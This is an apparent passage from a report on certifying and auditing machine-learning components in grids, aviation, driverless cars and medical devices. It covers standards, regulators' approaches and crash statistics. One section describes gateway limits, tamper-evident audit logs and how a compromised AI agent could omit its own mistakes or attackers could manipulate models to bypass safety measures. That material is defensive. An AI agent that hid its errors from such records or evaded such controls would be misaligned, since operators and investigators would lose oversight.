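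Power grids and factories commonly use IEC 62443. Engineers group the parts of a system that need similar protection into zones and control the connections between zones, called conduits. They give each zone a target security level from 1 (protection against accidental misuse) to 4 (protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources). The control room could put the forecaster, the battery commands and the protective relays in separate zones, so that an intruder in the forecaster's zone can't change the relays.

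The system requirements in IEC 62443 cover identifying people, software and devices, as well as least privilege and separation of duties. They also require that access controls not block essential functions. Level 3 adds a temporary supervisor override, and level 4 adds approval by two people for actions with serious effects. The standard advises against waiting for the second person when an emergency shutdown is necessary.

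Compliance with these three standards provides evidence for the claims about the model, its inputs and its permissions, but it does not show that the model's training data were free of tampering. An assessor should still inspect the installed system, because a certified product may have protections that nobody has switched on. CISA says organisations often disable the security features of modern industrial protocols to make equipment easier to connect.

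### Recent guidance on AI agents and industrial control

Nine agencies from seven countries address learned components directly in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They warn that attackers can manipulate data, models or deployment software to bypass safety measures. They prefer designs that push data out of the control network to the AI system without giving it a permanent connection back in. The forecaster fits this design easily, but the battery agents need the gateway and its limits because they have to send commands into the network.

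The agencies also want a tested way to return to conventional automation or manual control. They say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies acknowledge that international technical standards for AI are mostly suited to office systems. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its international partners advised organisations to introduce AI agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks, which makes an agent that can overload a transmission line a poor candidate for early use.

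The NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to try out existing standards on AI agents. The candidates include OAuth, which gives a program limited permission to act for a user, and SPIFFE, which gives running software a cryptographic identity. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) found a consensus in the responses to a related NIST inquiry that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

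The project's main limitation for shared systems is that Booth and colleagues concentrate on agents inside one enterprise and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. Until there is a standard for agents that cross organisational boundaries, the organisation running a shared system has to issue the identities itself and write the rules into its contracts.

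### What an audit record should contain

Access control limits what can happen, and an audit record lets an outsider work out what did happen. CISA's example of an audit trail lists timestamps, inputs and outputs. Investigators also need to know who acted, with what permission, which model was running and what the equipment did. An entry for a battery agent might look like this:

| Field | Example |
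|---|---|
| Actor | Battery agent 2, operated by company B |
| Authority | Permission 881, issued by the shift operator at 14:00, expires at 14:15 |
| Input reference | Hash and storage location of the line and battery readings |
| Model version | 6.2, with the hash of the installed file |
| Output | Requested a discharge of 26 MW |
| Action | Gateway reduced the request to 20 MW; battery reached 19.8 MW |
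| Time | 14:03:10, with the clock's known error |

The record needs separate fields for the model's output and the action taken, so that investigators can see both that the output of 26 MW was too high and that the battery did not discharge at that rate.

The gateway should write the entry, because a faulty or compromised agent could leave out its own mistakes. CISA recommends sending logs of privileged sessions out of the control network, with no path back in. When several companies keep records, differences between their clocks can make events appear in the wrong order. If company B's clock runs two seconds fast, a discharge that happened one second before a line failed will appear to have happened one second after it.

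The record doesn't show why the model's output was 26 MW. For a fixed network, investigators can run the archived model on the stored input, check that it gives the same output, and then vary the input to see what affects the output. This is harder for language models because developers usually build randomness into the models' outputs, so the record also has to include the random values and settings.

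### Detecting changes with a hash chain

Someone who caused an accident may want to alter the record. A hash chain makes this detectable by calculating each entry's hash from the entry itself and the previous hash:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, r_i),$$

where $r_i$ is the entry and $H$ the hash function. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256 on the complete entry. To keep the arithmetic visible, let the toy hash be the last three digits of 31 times the previous hash plus the battery's output in megawatts, starting from 7. The first hash is then 31 × 7 + 10 = 227. Suppose someone later changes the second entry from 20 MW to 12 MW.

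| Entry | Original output | Original hash | Altered output | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | 10 MW | 227 | 10 MW | 227 |
| 14:03:10 | 20 MW | 57 | 12 MW | 49 |
| 14:04:10 | 15 MW | 782 | 15 MW | 534 |

If the original hashes are still in the log, the mismatch starts at the second entry. But an attacker who controls the whole log can replace them with 49 and 534, making the altered chain consistent. Detecting the change then requires an outsider to have a copy of the original last hash, 782. In the control room, the gateway could send its latest hash to both battery companies and the regulator every minute. An attacker could then rewrite at most the last minute of entries without contradicting someone else's copy.

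Deleting the last entry also leaves a valid chain, so only an outside copy can reveal the deletion. A hash chain can't detect an event that nobody recorded or an entry that was false from the start. If a compromised sensor reports 12 MW when the battery is discharging at 20 MW, the chain preserves the wrong number. Comparing the log with an independent meter would reveal the error.

### How long to keep the record

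The retention period for audit records should depend on how long faults take to appear. International rules require air traffic services to keep recordings of communications and surveillance data for at least 30 days, or longer if an investigation needs them. Thirty days is long enough for a collision, but too short for a labelling fault that a supplier reports eight months after release.

Recordings can also disappear before anyone secures them. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours and recorded over the event before investigators could get the audio. The US Congress later required 25-hour recorders on new airliners. An operator of a learned component should similarly be able to stop all automatic deletion, including the deletion of old model versions, as soon as an accident happens.

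Keeping everything for years may be impractical. A 500-byte log entry every second takes up about 16 gigabytes a year, but a one-megabyte camera image every second takes up 86 gigabytes a day. A reasonable compromise is to keep the log entries and the raw inputs around alarms, overrides and monitor interventions for years, and other raw inputs for weeks. Part-IS requires organisations to keep records of security risks and incidents for at least five years. The EU AI Act separately requires logging for high-risk systems.

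### Who may read it

Audit records also show how individual people work. If managers use them to rank operators, an operator may hesitate to use the emergency account. The log can identify people by number, with the list matching numbers to names stored elsewhere under tighter access. Personal details should also stay outside the hash chain, because deleting them when privacy law requires it would break the chain. The chain can contain a hash of the details combined with a random number. Without the random number, someone could guess a name and check whether its hash matches.

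Commercial secrecy causes a similar conflict. A battery company's inputs and outputs may reveal its trading strategy to a competitor. The shared log can show every company the commands that affected common equipment, while an independent custodian holds the encrypted details. Before the system starts operating, the companies should agree on who can order the custodian to release those details, because after an accident each has a reason to refuse.

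Aviation has the clearest rules on access after an accident. Safety investigators get the recordings first, to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. EU law generally forbids other uses of cockpit voice recordings, although a court or other competent authority can order disclosure if the benefits outweigh the harm to future investigations. US law bars the national investigators from publishing the audio. Under a 2015 US law, the data in a car's crash recorder belongs to the car's owner or lessee. Others generally need consent or a court order to access it, with exceptions that include federal safety investigations.

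An investigator may have the complete log from a learned component and still be unable to use it if only the supplier can run the model or decode its inputs. The supplier may be partly at fault, so it shouldn't hold the only copy of the log or be the only one to interpret it. The contract should give investigators the archived model, the software needed to run it, and access to the supplier's engineers, with an independent expert present when those engineers explain the results.

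## Obtaining approval in aviation

A developer with a complete safety case still needs a regulator to accept it. In aviation, this usually takes four steps:

1. The regulator and the applicant settle the certification basis, which is the list of rules that apply to the product. If the design has a novel feature that the rules don't cover, the regulator adds a special condition.
2. They agree on a means of compliance for each rule.
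3. The applicant produces the evidence, and the regulator audits the work as it proceeds. Airborne software usually has four audits, covering planning, development, verification and the finished product.
4. The regulator finds that the product complies and issues the approval. In the United States, the FAA delegates many of these findings to the manufacturer's own staff, a practice that the Boeing 737 MAX accidents called into question.

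The second step, agreeing on a means of compliance, is the hardest for a learned component because DO-178C, the usual means for software, doesn't fit. The FAA records its agreement with the applicant in an issue paper, and EASA uses a certification review item. An applicant should start discussions with the regulator before training the final model. Otherwise, the regulator may ask for evidence that no longer exists, such as a record of who had access to the test data.

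EASA suggests that authorities ask basic questions before discussing a detailed route to approval. These include which decisions the system may influence, what it should not be used for, and how the applicant will detect declining performance in service. The authority must also decide which documents and test results it needs to see, and which of them need independent assessment.

### EASA writes general requirements first

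EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition for small aeroplanes, and the UK special condition mentioned earlier reproduces its text. EASA wrote its condition after applicants proposed neural networks in certification projects. According to the EASA condition, existing rules do not adequately cover explaining a system's behaviour or assessing its ethics. Its only requirement is that the applicant meet every applicable objective in EASA's first concept paper on machine learning. The concept paper is only guidance, but its objectives become binding on any project to which EASA applies the special condition.

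The applicable objectives depend partly on the severity of a failure and partly on the human role, which EASA divides into four levels. The examples in the table are illustrative and mostly based on systems from earlier sections.

| AI level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user interaction and no link to decisions | Software that sorts recorded flight data |
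| 1: assistance | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | Sign reader that shows signs to the pilot |
| 2: cooperation or collaboration | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Sign reader that triggers the brakes while the pilot supervises |
| 3: advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Aircraft that taxis without a pilot |

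A system with a low AI level may still need a high design assurance level. For example, a Level 1 aid that only gives advice could contribute to a fatal accident if pilots rely on it in fog.

EASA also expects a system to be explainable both to engineers and auditors, who need to understand why a model behaves as it does, and to pilots and controllers, who need information they can use in the moment. For the sign reader, an engineer might examine a map of the pixels that most affected an answer, but a pilot may need only an outline around the sign and a warning when the reading is doubtful. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports that EASA expects additional safety measures where developers can't fully explain a model. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*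 that calling a system AI does not justify less control or understanding of it.

EASA is now turning this guidance into regulation. In November 2025 it published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and both supervised and unsupervised learning (training on unlabelled data). According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the agency intends to add reinforcement learning, generative AI and other techniques later. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation.

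Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal. EASA also took comments until 12 August on Proposed Issue 03, which it released in June to succeed its 2024 concept paper. The new issue explores Level 3 and adds symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. In early December, EASA still listed the paper as proposed. An applicant today therefore works under the existing rules and any special conditions EASA sets for the project.

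### The FAA starts from individual projects

The FAA prefers to learn from real applications before writing general guidance. According to its roadmap, a single guideline specifying one type of evidence for all AI applications may not be feasible. The agency encourages companies to start with less critical functions and to agree on criteria through issue papers.

The roadmap also suggests gaining experience where society accepts more risk, such as on experimental aircraft and small drones. Level D may be appropriate for a system that could cause a loss of control on a small drone, while a similar system on an airliner could require level A.

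The FAA planned to turn its experience into general policy in stages. In 2024, it scheduled two draft policy documents for the end of that year and position papers on particular uses for early 2026. It set no date for the advisory circulars, which would describe a means of compliance open to every applicant. The FAA thought that internationally harmonised methods for highly critical learned components might be possible in three to five years, between 2027 and 2029.

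EASA's objectives are public, so a company can plan for them before it applies, but some may be excessive for a simple component. The FAA can tailor its criteria to the component, but a company without an issue paper of its own has less to plan from. The FAA acknowledges that uncertainty about acceptable methods is a barrier to bringing products to market.

### The Collins cruise-level adviser

The best-documented FAA project is the Recommended Cruise Level function from Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer. The function suggests an aircraft's best cruising altitude. A conventional algorithm can calculate this but needs a lot of computing power, so Collins trained a compact neural network to do it instead.

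The function is at level D because it only makes recommendations and the pilot decides whether to follow them. Collins chose it for that reason. Kyle Ford of Collins says in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) that the function "wasn't a new capability" and that the aim was to test the certification path. Collins worked with the FAA for more than a year.

To begin the issue paper process, Collins submitted a white paper with three kinds of evidence:

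- a description of the network's design and intended use, including its operating domain
- an account of how engineers collected and selected the data and trained the network, including their tools and settings
- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability and the criteria for an advisory function

The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could show compliance with the airworthiness rules. The approved issue paper covers the neural network version of the function under several technical standard orders (TSOs), the FAA's minimum performance standards for types of equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that the FAA held the network to the same safety standard as equivalent conventional software, even though it was only one part of a larger software product.

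Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, conclude that companies can certify machine learning under existing processes if they supply good enough evidence. The project supports the narrower conclusion that the FAA will agree on a method for a fixed network at level D. Agreeing on a means of compliance is the second of the four steps, and neither Evans nor Bezzecchi and colleagues report a finished approval.

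The adviser is also an unusually easy case. As with the collision avoidance tables described earlier, engineers could check the network's answers against an existing source of correct answers, which developers of image networks lack.

### Have regulators approved any learned components since?

Regulators and companies expected the first approvals in 2025. Dubois (2024), in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, reported that EASA's AI programme manager considered the framework ready to certify a Level 1 system in 2025.

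The leading candidate was a camera system from the Swiss company Daedalean that detects other aircraft. Daedalean dates its FAA issue paper and EASA certification review item to April 2022. By June 2025, the two regulators had completed two of the four audits for the aeroplane and helicopter versions, according to AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025). Both versions were to meet level C, and the company expected approval by the end of the year. No announcement of approval appears to have followed. AOPA reported that in August 2025 the drone maker Destinus announced it would acquire Daedalean and use its technology in unmanned aircraft.

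AVweb's *Universal Avionics Receives TSO Approval For Aperture* describes an FAA TSO authorisation for a video unit and says the unit uses machine learning to detect obstacles and guide taxiing. A TSO authorisation shows that equipment meets the standard for its type, but not that the FAA assessed a learned function, unless the authorisation states this.

The FAA also cites ACAS X, the latest collision avoidance standard, as an existing use of AI because its designers used machine learning to develop its risk models. But ACAS X stores its advice in tables that engineers can check entry by entry, so its approval has little relevance to approving neural networks.

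EASA's September 2026 summary of its recent AI work lists guidance, research and rulemaking, but no approved product. It is therefore most likely that companies have agreed on methods with both regulators, but that neither regulator has publicly announced approving an airborne neural network.

### Why DO-178C can work at level D

Some researchers have looked for a way to gain approval under the existing software standard instead of waiting for a new one. In a 2021 analysis, Dmitriev and colleagues found one by moving training into the design of the whole system. The software engineers then receive the trained network as a finished design to implement, much as they might receive a control diagram.

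In this arrangement, ordinary written requirements for what the network must do count as high-level software requirements, and the trained network counts as the low-level requirements.

At level D, DO-178C mostly concerns the software's written requirements. The developer must show that they are accurate, consistent and traceable to the system's requirements, test each one with normal and abnormal inputs, and show that the program runs properly on the target computer. None of this involves interpreting the network's weights. The objectives for planning, configuration management and quality assurance don't depend on the technology, so developers can meet them at any level.

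DO-178C contains no objectives for training data, which is the weakness of this route. A developer could meet every level D objective with a network trained on a poor dataset if the network passed tests based on the written requirements. Collins described its training data to the FAA, so even at level D a regulator may expect more than the existing standard requires.

### Reaching for level C

At level C, the developer must also verify the low-level requirements, which means verifying the network itself. The traceability and coverage problems described earlier then apply, and reviewers can't check that a network is accurate and consistent by reading it.

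In the 2023 study of the airport sign reader, Dmitriev and colleagues handled the most difficult level C objectives as follows:

| Objective | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level requirements are accurate and consistent | Reviewers can't read the weights | Test the networks on images |
| Low-level requirements trace to high-level ones | No link from weights to written requirements | Two networks and a monitor |
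| Safety engineers learn of requirements that the design adds | Nobody can tell what training added | Two networks and a monitor |
| Tests cover the low-level requirements | No useful measure of coverage for a network | Two networks and a monitor |
| Tests run every statement of code | Almost any image does so | Two networks and a monitor |

The study's summary credits the two-network design with five objectives, but its detailed list does so for only the four shown here. The fifth is to check how software components pass data and control to one another. Dmitriev and colleagues say ordinary methods can do this, but they left the check out of the study.

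One of the two networks has a main section of 19 layers and learned from images made with the FlightGear simulator. The other has 50 layers and learned from images made with X-Plane. Different people built them with different programming tools, and the requirements also call for different hardware. Under conventional rules for redundant designs, these differences mean that each network needs to meet only level D for the whole system to meet level C.

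The monitor passes on the first network's answer only if both networks name the same sign and put it in roughly the same place. It measures the agreement in position as

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area where the two boxes overlap}}{\text{total area the two boxes cover}}.$$

The score is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. The monitor accepts any score of 0.32 or higher. This is a loose test, because two boxes of equal size pass even if they share only 49 percent of their area.

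Dmitriev and colleagues set the monitor's threshold at 0.32 so that the system would be available more than 95 percent of the time. That limits how often the monitor blocks an answer, but not how often it lets a wrong one through. The statistics behind the threshold also contain an error. The paper reports a mean score of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.54, but scores between 0 and 1 with that mean can't have a standard deviation above $\sqrt{0.66 \times 0.34} = 0.47$.

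The level C argument depends on how often both networks make the same mistake, which the study does not report. Both were trained on simulated images that had to meet the same data requirements, so dirty or damaged signs may be missing from both training sets. An applicant would have to measure the rate of shared errors on real images. EASA might still reject level D for each network, because it does not lower a learned component's level just because the component is part of a larger system.

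The study is therefore a useful plan for an application, but it isn't a precedent. No regulator has made a finding on it.

### The draft joint standard

EUROCAE and SAE International plan a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, as an alternative to adapting DO-178C. It would add a layer between the existing standards for systems and those for software and hardware. Engineers would still begin with a hazard assessment, then apply the new standard to the learned component. They would take the component through the W-shaped process, then apply the existing standards to its code and hardware.

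SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) sets out the scope of the first issue as of its seventh draft:

| Included | Excluded |
|---|---|
| Models that stay fixed in service | Models that keep learning |
| Supervised learning | Reinforcement learning and other techniques, left for a second issue |
| Levels C and D, and the equivalent levels for ground systems | Levels A and B |
| Aircraft with or without a crew, and air traffic systems | Information security and human factors |

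If the hazard assessment gives a level above C, the applicant can't use the standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, could not agree on guidance for levels A and B.

Information security and human factors matter even at level C. The committee is preparing separate reports on both, but until those are published, an applicant has to find other methods for addressing these topics.

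The standard is also late. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. That August, the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The committee next meets on 7 December, which leaves little time to resolve disagreements before the target date. Reports with supporting information, worked examples and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027, so early users may have to apply the standard before any examples are published.

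After publication, EASA and the FAA would each still have to recognise ED-324 as an accepted means of compliance, as both did with DO-178C. EASA wants the standard in time for its own rulemaking, and its conditions are that the standard continues to cover both aircraft and air traffic systems, deals with the component from start to finish, and reflects a wide range of industry practice. The FAA has a more basic objection.

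### Should regulators judge the process or the model?

The FAA thinks the draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the finished one. A team could follow every step and still produce a poor model. In meetings with industry, the FAA has instead described six characteristics that determine whether a trained model will reliably meet its requirements. It expects applicants to write requirements for each characteristic and show that the deployed system meets them. The requirements in the table are invented examples for a cruise-level adviser.

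| Characteristic | What it covers | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the data | Within 1,000 feet of the conventional algorithm's answer in 99 percent of cases |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the operating domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | No recommendation if the aircraft's weight is outside the permitted range |
| Expected error | Statistical error when the model makes predictions | Average extra fuel use below 0.5 percent on new flights |
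| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | The fuel limit holds with 95 percent confidence |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | A one-knot change in wind moves the recommendation by at most 1,000 feet |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Data for every permitted band of weight, temperature and wind |

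These requirements are much easier to test than a statement that the developer managed the training properly. Ford similarly argues that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technology it uses.

However, the list defines unintended behaviour as what the model does outside its operating domain, which leaves out unintended behaviour within the domain. One example is the Boeing collision avoidance network that failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft. Such a fault might barely change the expected error if the situation is rare, so an applicant should also search for dangerous errors within the domain.

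SAE International and EUROCAE defend process objectives as a way to limit development errors and guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. They also describe their approach as performance-based, because system-level requirements set the performance the model must reach. The disagreement is therefore about emphasis, and the committee does not propose to approve models without testing them.

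One good reason to want process evidence as well is that demonstrating even the failure rate permitted at level C by testing alone would take 300,000 failure-free hours. Evidence of careful development gives an assessor reason to think that the model is better than the tests alone can show, though it can't replace the missing hours of testing.

The second reason is that some faults in the evidence cannot be found by examining the finished model. Suppose two teams submit identical networks with identical test scores. One team kept its test data separate, while the other used its test data to choose among 50 candidate networks. The second team's score is probably too optimistic, but a reviewer could learn this only from the development records. Data completeness, one of the FAA's characteristics, requires evidence about the data as well as the model.

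The FAA's approach is therefore strongest for simple components at level D, where a developer can test the finished model against known answers. At level C, and for any network that interprets images, a regulator needs both kinds of evidence.

Applicants who want to sell in both the United States and Europe will probably need both process records and tests of the finished model. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that separate certification efforts could make learned components too expensive to use. They recommend joint projects and wider use of the agreement under which the FAA and EASA can accept each other's findings. Until the regulators agree, they advise companies to build components that can meet the stricter regulator's requirement on each point. The process records should come first, because a developer can repeat a test on the finished model but can't go back and record how the team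 divided its data.

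## Obtaining approval for road vehicles and medical devices, and for their updates

Makers of cars and medical devices gather much the same evidence as avionics companies, including hazard analyses, test results and safety cases. The main difference is when regulators examine it. Some do so before the product goes on sale, while others let the manufacturer certify its own product, then intervene if something goes wrong. Cars and medical devices also tend to get new software more often than aircraft, so each regime needs a way to decide which updates require new approval.

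### Admitting driverless vehicles to the road

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two sets, which press reports often confuse. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve each vehicle type before sale and accept one another's approvals, such as EU members, Britain and Japan. The Global Technical Regulation is also open to countries with other systems, including the United States and China, but it doesn't bind manufacturers until a country writes it into national law.

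Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to member countries on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it takes effect after six months, so the earliest it can take effect is the end of January 2027. The secretary of the UN working party that drafted the rules expects it to take effect then, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

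GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the Global Technical Regulation as requiring manufacturers to run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, write a safety case, and monitor vehicles in service. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) adds that manufacturers' safety processes must be audited and cover the system's whole life, and that vehicles must store driving data. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk. The regulation sets no single pass mark, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) attributes to the safety case approach.

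This flexibility means assessors have to make difficult judgments, and two national authorities could read the same safety case and disagree about whether the remaining risk is reasonable. Because countries accept one another's approvals under Regulation No. 185, a manufacturer could apply to the authority it expects to be more lenient.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a more specific standard by requiring the government to write safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company is legally responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and a person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the system's driving. Withholding safety information from the regulator, or giving it false information, can be a crime. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half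 of 2027.

In the United States, no federal agency approves a car before sale, though some states, including California, require permits for driverless services. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, none of which sets a level of performance for automated driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls afterwards. In December 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles for a software update because its vehicles had passed stopped school buses. Under this system, NHTSA learns about many faults only after they appear on public roads.

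### What UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 require

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, helps manufacturers build the safety case that these regimes expect. It covers the whole autonomous product and lists many topics that the case's author must address or justify leaving out, such as unusual road users, maintenance mistakes and sensor faults. Developers must also define safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show if a claim in the case were false. If the case includes a claim that the car keeps a safe distance from cyclists, the operator must count how often the car comes too close. An independent assessor checks the case, but the standard sets no limit on crashes and doesn't prescribe particular road tests.

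ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the learned components inside a road vehicle. It extends ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers functions that perform too poorly. To follow it, engineers derive requirements for the component from the vehicle's safety requirements, manage the data, analyse how the model can fail, write an assurance argument and monitor the component in service. A developer could use AMLAS for much of this work.

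Neither document specifies how safe a system must be. A developer can follow both and still choose an acceptance limit that is too loose, as the SMIRK team may have done with its 93 percent accuracy requirement.

### Waymo's safety case and crash record

Waymo publishes more about its safety case than most operators. Its 2023 description divides the argument into three layers: the vehicle's equipment, its driving behaviour and the running of the service. Waymo applies approval guidelines to each release of the driving software before letting it operate without a human driver. A separate analysis covers whether the approval process is adequate. The company compares its collision avoidance with a model of an unimpaired human driver who is always watching the danger.

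Waymo uses crash statistics later in the process, to check whether its approval process predicted safety correctly. It does not treat them as proof that a release is safe enough. This order is right because the crash record combines many software versions, and a good average over old versions can't show that the newest one is safe.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the latest peer-reviewed comparison and covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo now applies the same methods to 271.3 million miles.

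The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has since published its own analysis, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024, which covered 977 incidents after they removed duplicates. Excluding incidents that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash left 736 with usable descriptions. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name, and answered yes or maybe for 22 percent. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, over about 50 million miles of driving.

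The rates below are per million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates for the IIHS study. The intervals are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes, taking the human rates as exact, so they reflect only chance variation in that number.

| Data | Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
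| Teoh and colleagues, to 2024 | Likely to be reported to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–76) |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85) |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85) |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99) |

The IIHS result depends on judgement, but plausible errors of judgement would not reverse it. Human drivers would have had about 203 reportable crashes over 50 million miles. For the two rates to be equal, Teoh and colleagues would have had to miss 139 such crashes, more than twice the number they found.

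Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers because about a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The airbag comparison uses no adjustment and still shows a large difference. Fatal crashes are too rare for 271 million miles to give a precise comparison.

### Compared with which drivers?

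The estimated benefit varies considerably with the human benchmark. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a reduction of only 35 percent in San Francisco, while Waymo reports a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes there. The two studies cover different years and kinds of crash. Waymo also weights the human crash rate towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most. This weighting is reasonable if those streets are more dangerous for everyone, but it makes the estimate depend on a model of local risk as well as a crash count.

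A report from Hunter College and the group Open Plans used a different benchmark, New York's professional ride-hail drivers, and put Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injury or death at 1.5 times theirs. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, objects that one crash accounts for a third of the report's case. In that crash, a human driving at 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars waiting at a red light in San Francisco, and one of those cars bumped an empty Waymo.

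If that means the case involves three crashes, a true ratio anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4 could produce the figure of 1.5 by chance, so New York can learn almost nothing from it. Professional drivers are still a sensible comparison for a taxi service, but Waymo points out that there are no public data on these drivers' crashes and mileage across a wide range of outcomes.

Others want a stricter benchmark than the average driver, because that average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes safety researcher Phil Koopman's view that the right comparison is a careful and competent driver, which is also the standard in the British Act. If such drivers had half the average crash rate, the IIHS reduction of 68 percent would shrink to 36 percent. Nobody can calculate the real figure, because no one records how many miles people drive while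 sober and attentive. An applicant in Britain will therefore need other evidence, such as simulated conflicts in which the system must perform at least as well as a model of a careful driver.

Empty vehicles also distort comparisons of injuries. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined federal reports from every operator and found that about half of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers. Among the crashes it compared, someone was hurt in 28 percent of those involving driverless cars and 66 percent of those involving human drivers. The share was 44 percent for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap. Having no passengers does prevent injuries, but it isn't evidence of how well a car drives.

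Jang found two other problems in the federal data. Companies record driverless operation differently, so a search for crashes with no operator returned 455 Waymo incidents and one from all other companies. Towing is also a poor measure of severity, because companies send a tow truck for any car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Reports of only the robotaxi being towed outnumber reports of the other vehicle being towed by 791 to 159, although the robotaxi is usually the vehicle that gets hit.

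There is also evidence that the differences are real. Jang compared the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers, which requires no mileage data. The share of crashes involving only one vehicle was roughly a fifth to a half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. In more severe rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

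*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) and The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* take opposite sides of the public dispute. The second is now closer to the truth when Waymo is compared with the average driver on ordinary streets in the cities studied. The remaining weakness in the evidence is that the operator supplies both the mileage and the crash descriptions. When Jang had a language model read the descriptions, the model identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that it was.

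These results can't help other operators, because those operators don't publish their mileage. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation (2026)* argues that federal crash reports are useful for spotting incidents but can't support safety comparisons without mileage data. The simplest improvement would be for NHTSA to require every operator to report its driverless miles by city, road type and software version.

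### How learned medical devices reach the American market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most machine-learning medical devices before sale, through one of three routes. Most use the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. De Novo classification is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials.

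The 510(k) route is quick when a close equivalent exists. But reviewers compare the new device with an older product, which may itself have reached the market the same way. A new image-reading network can therefore reach hospitals without a trial showing that patients benefit.

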